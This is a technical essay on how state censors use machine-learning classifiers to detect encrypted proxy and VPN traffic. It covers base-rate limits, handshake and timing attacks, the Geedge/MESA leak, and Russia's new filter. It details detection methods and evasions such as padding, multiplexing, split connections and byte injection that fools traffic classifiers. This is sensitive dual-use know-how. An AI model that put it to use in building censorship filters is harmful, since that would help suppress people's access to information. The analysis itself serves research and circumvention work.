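The voting arithmetic assumes that misclassifying one flow to a server doesn't make misclassifying the next more likely. But a server usually runs the same software all day, and if that software's traffic resembles a proxy's once, it probably will again.

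If 1,000 of a million innocent servers run a program that the classifier mistakes for a proxy 90% of the time, they add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the average FPR, but the 8-of-10 rule flags 930 of them. If there are also 100 real proxies, the rule catches 93, so its precision is 9%. Waiting for more flows would not help, because the classifier would keep making the same mistake.

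Wang and colleagues found signs that false flags cluster. In one test, 685 servers accounted for 90% of the false flags on TLS traffic, and in another, a single address accounted for up to 4.6% of all false flags. They suspected that particular server settings were the cause. But this evidence is weak, because a busy server gets more false flags than a quiet one even when errors are independent.

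Wails and colleagues tested a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.29% on campus traffic. If its errors were independent, it would flag half of 20 flows to an innocent server for fewer than one server in a billion billion. They saw this happen for about one in 410,911. The errors were therefore correlated, as the researchers expected to some degree, but they affected so few servers that the method still worked on that campus. At the final error rate they report, 2.4 per million servers, a country whose users contact 100 million servers would block about 240 by mistake. The number could be much higher because a national network probably carries more kinds of unusual software than a campus, although the censor could exempt servers after complaints.

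### Other ways round the base rate

The 2021 filter examined only traffic to certain hosting companies, which raises the base rate before classification. If, in the example of 10 million flows, these companies received 90% of the proxy flows but only 2% of the ordinary ones (the shares are invented), the crude classifier would flag 810 proxy flows and about 2,000 ordinary ones. Its precision would rise from 0.9% to 29%. But the censor would miss every proxy hosted elsewhere, such as in someone's home.

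In *Server, Client, or Relay?* (2026), Almutairi, Harfoush and Viniotis propose combining such a filter with another clue. A foreign proxy accepts connections from inside the country, and when a user visits a domestic site through it, it also opens connections back in. Ordinary servers seldom do both. The researchers tested this clue without the hosting filter on a day of Japanese backbone traffic, and it flagged 96 of 414 known relays and 179 of 97,651 other servers. They report an accuracy of 99.5%, but a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 99.6%. Only 35% of the flagged servers were known relays, and that share would fall to about 1% if only one server in 10,000 were a relay. The clue is therefore more useful for narrowing down suspects than for deciding what to block.

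A censor can use active probing to check flagged traffic before blocking it, so a false positive leads to a wasted probe instead of a blocked customer. Wang and colleagues estimated that their classifiers would have sent less than one flow per second to the probing stage on average on their campus networks, and 54 at the busiest moment. They assumed a probe that uses Tor's protocol and never makes a mistake, which would bring precision to 100% at any base rate. Probing is less reliable against tools that don't respond to strangers, because many innocent machines don't respond either.

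Temporary blocking, such as the GFW's three-minute blocks, doesn't improve precision, but it makes each mistake cheaper.

A censor can also tolerate errors. If it is willing to block 20 ordinary connections for each proxy connection it stops, it needs a precision of at least 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. The neural network meets that standard for obfs4 when 1 flow in 1,000 is circumvention, but not when 1 in 10,000 is. A censor willing to block 200 needs only 0.5%, and even the crude classifier is precise enough for that. A censor that blocks everything it hasn't approved doesn't need to recognise proxies. Wails and colleagues conclude that classifying single flows is probably too noisy for a censor to use, but that depends on how many errors the censor will tolerate as well as on the classifier.

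### Short-lived proxies and many addresses

Host-based detection works only if a proxy keeps its address long enough for the flags to add up. A service with 320 flows a day on one address reaches the 32-flow mark in under two and a half hours. If the service spreads the same traffic over 100 addresses, each address takes ten days to reach that mark, so the operator can stay below it by replacing the addresses every week.

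Snowflake, a Tor add-on, takes this further by using volunteers' web browsers as proxies. Each proxy serves one user at a time, and about half disappear within a day. In *The Game Has Changed*, Fares, Fulsundar and Hopper (2026) simulated such a system facing a censor that counts flagged connections to each server over the last few time steps and blocks any server whose count reaches a threshold.

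With a window of three steps and a threshold of three flags, fewer than 3% of users of conventional, long-lived proxies could still connect ten steps after the censor began counting, whichever classifier it used. The quality of the classifier mainly affected how many innocent servers the censor blocked. By the end of the simulation, it had blocked 3% of them with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 27% with rates of 90% and 1%. Raising the threshold from three flags to nine cut that 27% to about 5%, close to the better classifier's 3%, and barely slowed the blocking of proxies.

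Snowflake held up against the same censor. Of the users who had to wait for a proxy, 94% got one within two steps, even when the censor used the best classifier. But the simulation draws each false positive at random, so it leaves out the clustering that would make voting less reliable. It also leaves out blocking by network. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) found that blocking 1% of the networks where Snowflake proxies appeared would cut off over 30% of the proxies.

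Short-lived proxies also do nothing to disguise individual flows. Snowflake's data connections were the easiest to detect of those Wails and colleagues tested, because they last much longer than most UDP traffic. The neural network caught nearly all of them and wrongly flagged only 0.006% of other UDP flows. That gives a precision of 95% when there are 1,000 ordinary flows for each Snowflake flow and about 64% when there are 10,000, even without combining results for each server. Fares and colleagues note that Snowflake's real outages have come from censors blocking its flows rather than its proxies.

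A tool with fixed servers can instead try to make each flow less recognisable. Halving the gap between the censor's true positive rate and false positive rate quadruples the number of flows it needs under the Hoeffding formula. Wu and colleagues report that a censor looking for known tunnels does little better than guessing against *obfsgen*. If that left a gap of five percentage points, the censor would have to watch more than 11,000 of a server's flows instead of 32.

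## What machine learning can infer from encrypted traffic

A censor can see the shape of an encrypted flow and read its TCP headers, which carry control flags, acknowledgements of data received, and the amount of data the receiver is ready to accept. Proxy protocols change these features very little. Most add only 20 to 60 bytes to a message, so a browser's 517-byte opening message is still a medium-sized packet after encryption, and a reply of several thousand bytes still fills several packets.

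Tunnelling also leaves traces because it puts one connection inside another. When someone opens an HTTPS site through a proxy, their encrypted connection to the proxy carries a second one between the browser and the website. The inner connection needs its own opening messages, and its data has farther to travel, which adds delay. Random padding makes packets bigger, but it can't remove those messages or shorten the delay. Researchers have built one attack that uses the extra messages and another that uses the extra distance, and each works against many proxy protocols.

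### A handshake inside the tunnel

In *Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes*, Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues (2024) look for the TLS handshake of the connection carried inside a proxy's encrypted traffic. In TLS 1.2, the browser sends a greeting, usually of 200 to 550 bytes. The website replies with its certificates, often several thousand bytes, and the browser then sends a short message with key material. The messages always come in this order because each depends on the one before. A direct HTTPS connection has only one such handshake, which comes at the start and is partly readable, so a second one within the encrypted data suggests a proxy.

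The detector reads the first 25 data packets of a flow. If the outer connection is TLS, it first discards that connection's own handshake. It then writes the packets as a list of sizes such as +517, −1400, −1400, +80, where a plus sign means that the packet came from the user. Two tests follow:

1. **Packet sequences.** The detector sorts sizes into four ranges: up to 160 bytes, 161 to 600, 601 to 1,210, and larger. With two directions, that makes eight kinds of packet and 512 possible runs of three. A chi-squared distance measures whether the mix of runs is closer to that of known TLS handshakes or to that of other traffic. The most telling run is a medium packet out, a large one in and a small one out, which matches the three messages above.
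2. **Bursts.** The detector adds up neighbouring packets that travel in the same direction and compares five bursts in a row with the average TLS 1.2 handshake. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each burst normally varies. An extra 1,000 bytes of certificates counts for little, but an extra 1,000 bytes in the greeting counts for a lot.

The detector flags a flow only if it passes both tests. The training data consisted of about 33 million ordinary flows, most of them TLS, from Merit, a regional American internet provider. It included no proxy traffic.

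The researchers ran the detector at Merit for 30 days in 2023, on a sample of more than 110 million flows, while their own machine on the same network loaded 1,000 popular domains through various proxies. They counted every flag on other people's traffic as a false positive, since few Americans need these tools. The false positive rates below apply to ordinary traffic that looks like the tool's outer layer, which is either TLS or a protocol that Merit's monitoring software could not identify.

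| Tool and setting | Outer layer | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowsocks | Unidentified | 85% | 0.44% |
| VMess | Unidentified | 77% | 0.44% |
| VLESS | TLS | 75% | 0.05% |
| Trojan | TLS | 74% | 0.05% |
| VMess, two streams per connection | Unidentified | 23% | 0.44% |
| Trojan, up to eight streams | TLS | 18% | 0.05% |
| NaiveProxy | TLS | 33% | 0.05% |
| XTLS-Vision | TLS | 51% | 0.20% |
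| obfs4 | Unidentified | 44% | 0.61% |

Padding helped less than many developers had assumed. VMess adds up to 63 random bytes, which in one configuration reduced detection only from 86% to 69%. XTLS-Vision, a VLESS add-on, pads its early packets to between 900 and 1,400 bytes, so their sizes reveal almost nothing. To detect it, the researchers applied the same padding to their ordinary training flows and relied on packet directions and the enlarged bursts. This still detected half of its flows, but with almost four times as many false positives.

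Multiplexing worked better. It sends several of the browser's connections through one tunnel connection, where their packets interleave and break up the handshake pattern. Combining two streams reduced detection of VMess from 77% to 23%, but the pattern reappears when only one stream is active.

The true positive rates apply only to TLS 1.2, which the researchers forced their browser to use. When they let it choose, 62% of its flows used TLS 1.3, whose handshake is one round trip shorter and so resembles other traffic more often by chance. With that mix, a detector for TLS 1.2 alone would catch roughly 30% of flows from the four main tools, and probably fewer today as more sites adopt TLS 1.3.

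Xue and colleagues argue that a moderate detection rate is enough, because a browsing session produces hundreds of flows and the censor needs to catch only one to block the server. But blocking a server after one flag also blocks any innocent server that is falsely flagged once. At Merit, the 63,887 false flags involved 7,100 server endpoints, with streaming, gaming and content-delivery services among those flagged most often. If 1 flow in 10,000 were circumvention, only about 12% of flags would be correct, even at the TLS 1.2 detection rates.

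The same study describes a much simpler test for TLS-based proxies. After the outer handshake, a direct connection usually carries one request and one response, whereas a proxied connection carries a second handshake. A censor that ignored every flow with at most two round trips and a first burst under 300 bytes would remove 82.5% of ordinary TLS flows but only 1.5% of proxied ones, raising the ratio of proxied to ordinary flows about 5.6-fold. Padding and multiplexing can't defeat this rule, because they only add bytes and round trips.

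### Acknowledgements that arrive too soon

Xue, Stanley and colleagues published the other attack in 2025, in *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic*. The attack compares the round-trip time for TCP's acknowledgement of a request with the round-trip time for the reply itself.

A proxy acknowledges a request as soon as it arrives, but has to get the reply from the website. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds between the user and the proxy, and 30 between the proxy and the website, the acknowledgement takes 50 milliseconds and the reply at least 80. On a direct connection, the website sends both, and the reply follows the acknowledgement as soon as the site has prepared it. The extra 30 milliseconds depend only on the distance between the proxy and the website, so the censor can measure them from anywhere between the user and the proxy.

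Encrypted replies, unlike acknowledgements, don't carry numbers that show which packet they answer, and a browser may send two requests before the first reply arrives. The detector therefore estimates the reply time from three request-and-reply pairs. It shifts the outgoing packets one millisecond at a time to find the shift that best lines them up with the incoming ones. Then it subtracts the acknowledgement time and checks whether the difference is at least 15 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 600 miles between proxy and website.

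One long gap proves little, since a slow website can cause one too. In the researchers' measurements, gaps reached 15 milliseconds about 5% of the time on direct connections and about 50% of the time on simulated proxied ones. A long gap therefore multiplies the odds of a proxy by 0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10, and a short one multiplies them by 0.50 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.53. Long, short, long gives 10 × 0.53 × 10 ≈ 53. The detector flags the flow once this product passes a chosen threshold. (The real calculation also corrects for the fact that successive gaps on one connection are related.)

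The researchers loaded 5,000 popular sites through three proxies from five places, including Hong Kong and Chelyabinsk in Russia. They set the detector's threshold to flag 1% of 102 million ordinary flows at Merit. At that threshold, it caught only about 20% of proxied flows, largely because many popular sites keep copies on servers close to the proxy. But 71% to 83% of visits to a website produced at least one flagged flow. When the user's own computer looked up the site's address, the share rose to 84% to 93%, because the lookup often returned a server near the user and far from the proxy.

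The figures for whole visits overstate the attack's strength, because ordinary visits also open dozens of connections. If a visit opens 40 and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them independently, a third of ordinary visits will produce a flag. A proxy can be identified because all its flags point to the same server. With true and false positive rates of 20% and 1%, the voting method of Wails and colleagues would need about 800 flows per server, compared with 32 for their neural network.

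Many false positives came from connections that fetch email over the IMAP protocol, which made up less than 1% of Merit's traffic but a third of all flags. A censor could reduce the false positive rate to about 0.7% by exempting these connections, but proxy operators could then disguise their proxies as mail servers.

The random delays that obfs4 can add to hide its timing made it easier to detect, because delaying a reply widens the gap that the detector measures. Delaying the proxy's acknowledgements by up to half a second cut detections by more than half, although such slow acknowledgements might themselves stand out. Multiplexing also helped, but the median multiplexed flow contained more requests and replies than 97% of Merit's flows. Sending uploads and downloads over separate connections defeated the detector completely, because no single flow contained both a request and its reply.

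### What larger models add

Both attacks apply fairly simple statistics to features that researchers picked. Deep learning can find features on its own, and pretrained models can also learn from unlabelled traffic. During pretraining, the model predicts hidden parts of recorded packets, much as a language model predicts missing words. Engineers then train it further on a smaller labelled set.

Lantern's index summarises one such model from 2026, TrafficMoE, which was pretrained on 30 gigabytes of traffic. Its F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, was 97.7% on a Tor dataset, 92.6% for distinguishing types of service inside VPN traffic and 88.7% for distinguishing applications. In these tests the model sorted traffic into known categories and did not have to find a few proxies among millions of ordinary flows. The pretraining data included the non-VPN half of a 2016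 collection, and the VPN tests apparently used the other half. A model may do well on such a test partly because it has already trained on traffic from the same network.

Adding random bytes to packets can also make models that read packet contents much less accurate. *AEGIS* (Ferrel, 2026) cites an experiment in which ET-BERT, an earlier pretrained model that scored above 99% on standard tests, fell to 26% accuracy when attackers put random bytes at the start of packets.

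*Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026) examines residential proxies, services that route customers' traffic through other people's home devices. A home device's internet provider can see two connections, one between the device and the proxy company and one between the device and the website. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to judge from the first 50 packets of each connection whether the two carry the same traffic. It reached 99% precision and a 99% true positive rate. When the researchers altered the timing and sizes of packets to evade it, its F1 score stayed above 92%.

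An older detector that relied heavily on the gap between TCP and TLS timing did much worse than the transformer. Its true positive rate fell from 99% to 8% when the researchers simulated a device that stored the first TLS message and released it at a normal-looking moment. But this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a larger model, because the transformer could also examine a second connection. A censor watching users connect to a foreign proxy normally sees only one of the two.

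### Why test scores can mislead

AEGIS reads six numbers for each of 1,000 consecutive packets, including size, timing, direction and TCP control flags. Its near-perfect true positive rate shows how much a score can depend on the test data. The rate covers all the traffic that Ferrel labelled malicious, and less than 30% of that traffic came from evasion tools such as VLESS Reality, a version of VLESS that borrows a real website's TLS identity. The rest came from botnets and other malware.

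Ferrel pooled the sequences and randomly assigned 80% to training and 20% to testing. Sequences from the same recording, perhaps even the same connection, could therefore end up in both sets, a problem known as leakage. Wails and colleagues avoided it by keeping all flows to a given destination in the same set.

The benign and malicious data also came from different recordings. AEGIS counts a packet as outgoing only if it comes from a private address, the kind used inside homes and offices. One of the benign sources was backbone traffic, which runs almost entirely between public addresses, so nearly all its packets would have the same direction value. Part of the model's score could therefore reflect differences between the sources of the recordings rather than between benign and malicious traffic.

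In a separate live test, AEGIS detected all the traffic from two other tools, including ProtonVPN, but only 1.17% of VLESS Reality traffic when a person was browsing through it. Ferrel doesn't give the size of this sample. If the 1.17% rate is right, AEGIS flags such traffic only about five times as often as ordinary traffic, and the voting method would need more than 300,000 sequences from one server.

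Ferrel calls this a theoretical limit on detection from traffic shape, arguing that the proxy adds almost no timing pattern of its own and so preserves the user's irregular timing. The handshake attack gives a reason to doubt this, because the browser produces the inner handshake whether a person or a script is clicking, and the handshake was still detectable in half of XTLS-Vision's flows. But Xue and colleagues generated their proxy traffic with a script, as Wails and colleagues did. AEGIS's poor result with a human user suggests that a classifier trained on scripted browsing may learn to recognise scripts instead of proxies.

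A "closed-world" test, which contains only the kinds of traffic the classifier saw in training, can also overstate a model's accuracy. In *Efficacy of Full-Packet Encryption in Mitigating Protocol Detection*, Parker (2024) trained a decision tree to separate packets of a fully encrypted VPN protocol from the traffic of a single web server. The tree misclassified one of 78,925 packets. But when Parker replaced the web traffic with random bytes, none of the eight kinds of model tested did meaningfully better than guessing. The tree had probably learned only to recognize random-looking packets, which the GFW's 2021 filter already detected.

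Models also lose accuracy when traffic changes. *Mitigating Proxy-Induced Traffic Drift in Website Fingerprinting via Model-Agnostic Traffic Tailoring* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests six deep learning models that guess which of 80 websites a proxy user is visiting. All six had F1 scores above 0.94 when training and testing used the same proxy protocol. When the test protocol was missing from the training data, scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.92. Removing some of each protocol's distinctive packets and rescaling the rest raised these scores by 0.12 on average.

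Browser updates also changed the traffic. Firefox's background connections became larger from version 137, and the researchers recommend updating their size filter every two or three versions (about every two to three months). They were identifying websites within known proxy traffic, but a classifier that detects proxies would also need regular retraining if it relied on such details.

### The cost at national speed

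Ferrel estimates that AEGIS could process up to 40 million packets per second on one consumer graphics card. If packets averaged about 1,060 bytes, as in the flows that Xue and colleagues analysed at Merit, the TSPU's 382 terabits per second would be some 45 billion packets per second, which would take about 1,100 cards to process. This is a rough calculation from a theoretical maximum, but a large state could afford even several times as many cards. Simpler models don't need graphics cards. Parker's decision tree classified about 548,000 packets per second on one thread of a desktop processor.

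Collecting the features may take more computing power than classifying them. At Merit, a single server running 23 copies of a traffic monitor could not keep up with 50 gigabits per second, so Xue and colleagues examined only one flow in eight. At that rate, covering the TSPU's full capacity would take about 61,000 servers. A censor would need far fewer, because its filtering equipment already tracks connections and runs faster software than a research monitor.

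Classifiers that need more packets also need more memory. AEGIS stores about 24 kilobytes for each sequence of 1,000 packets, so following 10 million connections at once would take 240 gigabytes of memory. Storing the size and arrival time of 25 packets, as the handshake detector does, would take about 2 gigabytes. Using fewer packets also allows an earlier decision, and many connections end long before their thousandth packet.

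A simple first test reduces both computation and mistakes. Ali and colleagues propose running decision trees on the first 20 packets of every connection and using the transformer only on suspicious ones. The rule based on round trips and the first burst could serve as the first test for TLS proxies, since it dismisses more than four-fifths of ordinary flows without a trained model.

### What learning contributes

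The two attacks by Xue and colleagues work mostly because the researchers chose good features. The timing attack needs a 15-millisecond threshold and two measured probabilities. The handshake attack learns typical sizes and variations from data, but people decided that it should look for a handshake. A hand-written rule for "medium out, large in, small out" might catch many of the same flows, probably with more false positives. Even when a classifier must learn from examples, it may not need many. Yu and colleagues used short packet sequences from at most 400 flows per protocol to tell VMess, Shadowsocks and Trojan apart, and misidentified fewer than 0.6% of flows.

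Machine learning helps more when the pattern is hard to describe or keeps changing. Wails and colleagues' neural network detected an altered version of obfs4 after retraining, and Xue and colleagues adapted to XTLS-Vision by padding their training data and refitting their model. A censor with such a system can respond to a new disguise by collecting examples of it, without first working out which features reveal it.

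A machine learning model needs realistic examples of ordinary traffic. Censors have better access to these than researchers do, because they can record real users across a whole country. Most outside researchers have to rely on a campus network, one cooperative provider or old public datasets.

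## What censors are known to have deployed

A censor with good data may not have trained classifiers on it, and may not use the classifiers it has trained in its filters. The best evidence of what China has deployed comes from a leak of a contractor's source code, work tickets and device logs. For Russia, the best evidence comes from press reports on planning documents, which give costs and targets but few technical details.

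### The Geedge and MESA leak

On 11 September 2025 the group Enlace Hacktivista published about 600 gigabytes of internal files from Geedge Networks, which sells filtering systems, and from MESA Lab, a research team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both have close ties to Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* traces MESA to a laboratory that Fang set up in 2008. Fang became chief scientist of Geedge when it was founded in 2018, and many of its engineers came from MESA. The company serves governments abroad and within China, including those of Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian.

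About 500 gigabytes of the leak are a copy of the server that distributes Geedge's software packages. The rest is mostly code, documentation and engineers' fault reports. S2W, a security company, infers from timestamps that the breach happened in late November 2024, so the files can't show what Geedge has built or installed since.

The leaked files also contain few explicit blocklists, which Geedge treats as its customers' data. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, in *Geedge Cases* (2026), extracted everything in the leak that looked like a domain name and kept the 6.9 million names that existed. When they tested these from two Chinese cities, only 218,339, or about 3%, were blocked. Many of the names came from recordings of network traffic or from lists of popular sites, so a name's presence in the leak is weak evidence that anyone blocks it. Still, across China, Myanmar, Pakistan and Algeria,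 the leak led the team to almost 299,000 blocked domains that appear on neither of the two lists researchers most often test.

One of the documents describes Geedge's equipment at work on a mobile network in the Chinese city of Quanzhou in 2021. The equipment had rules to allow approved websites, block gambling sites and fraudulent apps, and intercept downloads of Android apps.

### How the Tiangou Secure Gateway recognises a tool

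Geedge's main product is a firewall called the Tiangou Secure Gateway (TSG). Much of the public detail about how it works comes from an index of the leak, which Lantern maintains for developers of circumvention tools. A language model reads the leaked files and writes findings, each with a confidence grade. The index includes a warning that a single support ticket is not a verified fact, and at least one of its summaries misstates the document it quotes.

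A TSG rule pairs a condition with an action. The condition may be a list of IP addresses, a domain name or an app that the device has recognised, and the action may be to allow or block the connection. To recognise apps, TSG uses signatures from a system called AppSketch. According to Lantern (2026), a Geedge employee runs the app on a virtual Android phone while the system records its traffic, and software then analyses the recording to produce a signature. One batch in the leak contains more than 200 signature files, most of them for a single VPN app. Lantern dates the files to between June and November 2024.

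Many of the signatures are simple. Two from 4 November 2024 target Lantern's own tool. One matches the product's domain name, and the other lists 1,604 IP addresses, according to Lantern. Geedge also blocked several apps built on V2Ray, the software that introduced the VMess protocol. Lantern's *VMess (V2Ray)* shows that it blocked the fixed domains from which the apps fetch settings or lists of servers, rather than trying to recognise the protocol. The signature for IvacyVPN examines the traffic itself. It matches a first packet of exactly 42 bytes that starts with a particular sequence, so it still works if the company changes its servers.

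Rules of this kind need constant maintenance, but the equipment can hold many of them. In 2024, one copy of TSG's rule engine held 545,441 domain rules and 404,141 address rules, according to a fault report summarised by Lantern. Loading 500,000 new domain rules took about 95 minutes until engineers added a faster fallback.

Device logs show that some of these signatures were in use. Lantern reports that 206 of 213 sessions sampled on a TSG device in Beijing carried a blocking label naming QuarkVPN. But TSG does not block every tool it recognises. In November 2024 logs from the Myanmar operator Mytel, Lantern's *glimpse_detector* found sessions that the device had identified as Hotspot Shield VPN but let through under an allow rule.

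A MESA overview describes a second stage that uses statistical features to analyze traffic that matches no signature. Lantern's *Fully-encrypted protocol detection* lists several examples from the leak. One database query looks for users who, within five seconds, contact at least 30 different servers on high-numbered ports, exchange only a few packets with each and use a protocol that TSG can't identify. MESA also packaged a standard set of randomness tests and tried them on Telegram traffic and WeChat voice calls. WeChat was a sensible choice because its encrypted calls may also look random, and a filter that blocked them would disrupt China's most popular messenger. Neither the query nor the tests need a trained model.

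### The rebuilt firewall

Source code shows what a product can do, but not whether the GFW uses it. To test whether it does, Ablove, Walker and colleagues assembled code from several repositories into a working copy of TSG (*Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, 2026). They could then see which protocols TSG reads and how its blocking rules are written, and look for quirks that would identify it from outside.

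Ablove and colleagues found distinctive behaviour in the filter's handling of unusual packets and in its home-made random number generators. A filter that forges a packet has to fill some of its fields with invented numbers, and an unusual generator leaves a pattern in them. Researchers can provoke China's Great Firewall into forging packets and check for the same pattern. Ablove and colleagues found matching behaviour in the Great Firewall.

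The match covers only part of the firewall. Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* describes TSG as one of the GFW's three known filtering capabilities. Security researcher Bill Marczak, whose post the bulletin quotes, wrote more specifically that the code matched one of the three known DNS injectors, the machines that forge replies to DNS queries. The match ties Geedge's code to the national firewall, but it doesn't show that Geedge built the 2021 filter against random-looking traffic or the system that blocked TLS-based tools in 2022.

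The code was also in poor condition. In a passage quoted by Risky Bulletin, Ablove and colleagues describe core components written in C, where a small mistake can corrupt a program's memory, as well as code copied from several other parties and "transitional" parts that had become permanent. An update to the AppSketch database once made the packet-processing engine restart. They think TSG's complexity makes it harder to evade but also harder for Geedge to keep working correctly.

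### Where machine learning appears

The leak contains many references to machine learning, but most come from research projects. The main examples reached very different stages:

| What the system tries to recognise | Furthest stage documented |
|---|---|
| Voice calls in encrypted traffic | Ran on live traffic at a test site in Xinjiang |
| Encrypted video streams | Scheduled for live deployment in late 2021 |
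| Titles of YouTube videos | Working system in 2024 that observed but did not block |
| Psiphon and several commercial VPNs | Experiments on recorded traffic in 2023 |
| Websites visited through Tor's obfs4, meek and Snowflake | Experiments on recorded traffic |
| Servers for VPNs, proxies and Tor | Student thesis project |

The voice detector is the clearest case of a trained model scoring live traffic. The site in Xinjiang running it carried 25 to 70 gigabits per second and was losing packets. According to Lantern, engineers found that the model's plug-in was making parts of the program wait for each other. They switched off voice recognition and the losses stopped. TSG could therefore run such a model, but in this case it interfered with the firewall's basic work, and the engineers could do without it. Geedge may since have fixed the software fault responsible.

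MESA's notes from November and December 2021 describe rules for encrypted video that are based on bursts of packets. According to Lantern, the team trained the system with machine learning and modified the packet-processing engine to record more features for further training. The notes show that a first version had a deployment date, but not whether it was deployed on time.

The system for identifying YouTube videos compares the sizes of successive pieces of an encrypted video with those in a library of more than 1,000 known videos. After six pieces, or about 12 seconds of viewing, it identified the right video 96% of the time, according to a 2024 presentation summarised in Lantern's *Website fingerprinting*. The team had not tried blocking videos this way and did not know whether YouTube would respond by adding random padding. The 96% figure covers only videos in the library, so it doesn't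 show how often the system would mistake another video for one of them.

MESA's work on circumvention tools was less advanced. According to Lantern, a researcher reduced recordings of Psiphon, Surfshark, TorGuard and Hotspot Shield to flow statistics for the 2023 experiments and trained classifiers on them. A doctoral student supervised by Fang tried to identify the sites that Tor users visit and reached 86% accuracy on a set of 500 ordinary sites and 850 hidden services (sites reachable only through Tor). MESA researchers also built a classifier to detect Geneva, a program that searches for gaps in filters. These projects show what MESA was interested in and trained its students to do, but a thesis or a set of test scripts isn't evidence that a filter uses the method.

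InterSecLab, a research group, spent nine months analysing the leaked documents. Its report lists machine learning classifiers among TSG's components, according to a summary by Lantern. The voice detector supports that description. But a feature may be switched off, and none of the device logs described above records a learned classifier blocking a circumvention tool.

### The laboratory's note on false positives

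One document contains notes by someone at MESA on the handshake attack by Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues, which detects a TLS connection inside a proxy's traffic. According to Lantern's English summary, the note-taker estimates that false positive rates below 0.6% would be acceptable for the GFW.

The Chinese text that Lantern quotes is less revealing. In it, MESA notes that the paper recommends looking at rates below 0.6% and that the paper estimates the GFW looks at the same range. The figure therefore comes from outside researchers. Xue and colleagues may have taken it from Wu and colleagues, who estimated the same false positive rate for the GFW's 2021 filter. The note doesn't show that MESA agreed with the estimate or that the GFW has such a limit.

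A detector with a false positive rate of 0.6% and a true positive rate of 80% would flag about 75 ordinary flows for each proxy flow it caught, if one flow in every 10,000 were a proxy flow. A censor would probably have to target such a detector narrowly, as the GFW did with its 2021 filter.

The notes also list the attack's weaknesses, including poor results against tools that combine several streams in one connection. They include complaints that the paper's code had not been released and that the attack had not been tested on UDP and QUIC. MESA was evidently paying attention to the practical limits of this research.

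### The export business

Geedge's known foreign customers are Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. The files also mention at least one country that investigators have not identified. InterSecLab argues that Chinese companies learn from each installation as well as earning money from it.

In Pakistan, Geedge took over from the Canadian company Sandvine, which ended its contract there in 2023 under pressure from US sanctions. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), Geedge built on the equipment Sandvine had left behind and improved the filtering system's ability to detect and block circumvention tools.

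The Pakistani installation can also link traffic to individual people. Lantern's *CyberNarrator / vpn-thwarting* describes a component that takes login records from four mobile operators, matches each session to a phone number and updates the firewall's rules about every ten seconds. A rule can then still apply to a subscriber whose IP address has changed.

Pakistan's traffic may also have served as training data. The thesis project on VPN, proxy and Tor servers used a graph neural network, which learns from the pattern of who connects to whom. According to Lantern, its one day of training data came from a database whose name contains the code for Geedge's Pakistani site. A commercial address-checking service supplied the labels. This supports InterSecLab's argument, but the evidence is one student project, and only the database's name links the data to Pakistan.

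Work in Myanmar also began in 2023, two years after the military coup. Geedge kept a list of VPNs for the country, and the Mytel logs show TSG classifying real users' sessions in Yangon. Lantern reports that OONI, the volunteer measurement project, found access to the circumvention tool Psiphon "highly limited" there from June 2024 to March 2025. The timing fits Geedge's presence, but the tests can't show whose equipment did the blocking. Geedge could target Psiphon because it collected the tool's server addresses and added them to a live blocklist about once an hour.

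Ethiopia used the same app-recognition system as Xinjiang and Fujian. An internal performance comparison shows the same type of AppSketch log at all three, according to Lantern. A signature that Geedge wrote for one customer could therefore work for the others with little extra effort, though each government chooses its own rules. In Sheffey and colleagues' study, the files with the most censored domains also carry Ethiopia's code, but they seem to be lists of sites that users visited, not blocklists.

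The evidence is thinnest for Kazakhstan. The leak identifies it as a customer, but Sheffey and colleagues could not find a suitable connection from which to test blocking there or in Ethiopia.

### Scoring live traffic or learning offline

A censor can use machine learning in two main ways. In the first, the filtering device runs the trained model itself and blocks or slows any flow that scores high enough. Geedge's voice detector worked on live traffic in this way, although the index has no record of it blocking anything. Such a filter can catch a tool on its first day, before the censor has heard of it. But the device has to run the model alongside its other work, and every false positive affects a user immediately.

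The other way is to run the model outside the filter, on separate computers that analyse recorded traffic. The censor then uses the results to write signatures or address lists for its existing devices. For example, a model might group unidentified flows that resemble each other. An engineer might then find that one group comes from a new VPN app whose first packet always has the same length and opening bytes, and write a rule to match it. According to Lantern, one document in the leak describes a similar database, which sorts unknown protocols into groups so that staff can name them. That finding has a medium confidence grade in the index.

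Offline learning is slower, and a circumvention tool keeps working until the next update reaches the devices. But offline learning is better suited to rare traffic. A model with a 1% false positive rate would be almost useless for blocking individual flows, yet it could still reduce millions of servers to a list of suspects for staff or active probes to check. The censor can also test a new signature on recorded traffic and discard the signature if it matches too much. The devices need no extra computing power because they still only match rules.

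Outside observers may be unable to distinguish a signature produced by a trained model from one an engineer wrote by hand. The shortage of visible machine learning in the GFW's behaviour is therefore weak evidence against its use offline, and stronger evidence against its widespread use to score live traffic.

### Russia's machine learning filter

In early 2026 Forbes Russia reported that Roskomnadzor planned to build a traffic filter based on machine learning. At the time, observers expected it to use Astra AI, a product of the Russian software company Astra Group. By November the regulator had built the system at a cost of 2.27 billion roubles, according to Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026). The article summarises a later Forbes Russia report on Roskomnadzor's digital programme for 2026 to 2028.

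According to the programme document, the system uses a Russian-made model on Roskomnadzor's own infrastructure. The regulator has integrated it into the central system that protects the Russian part of the internet, where it supplements the TSPU filtering boxes in operators' networks. The document gives no further details about the filter, such as its true and false positive rates or whether the model can block traffic without a person's approval.

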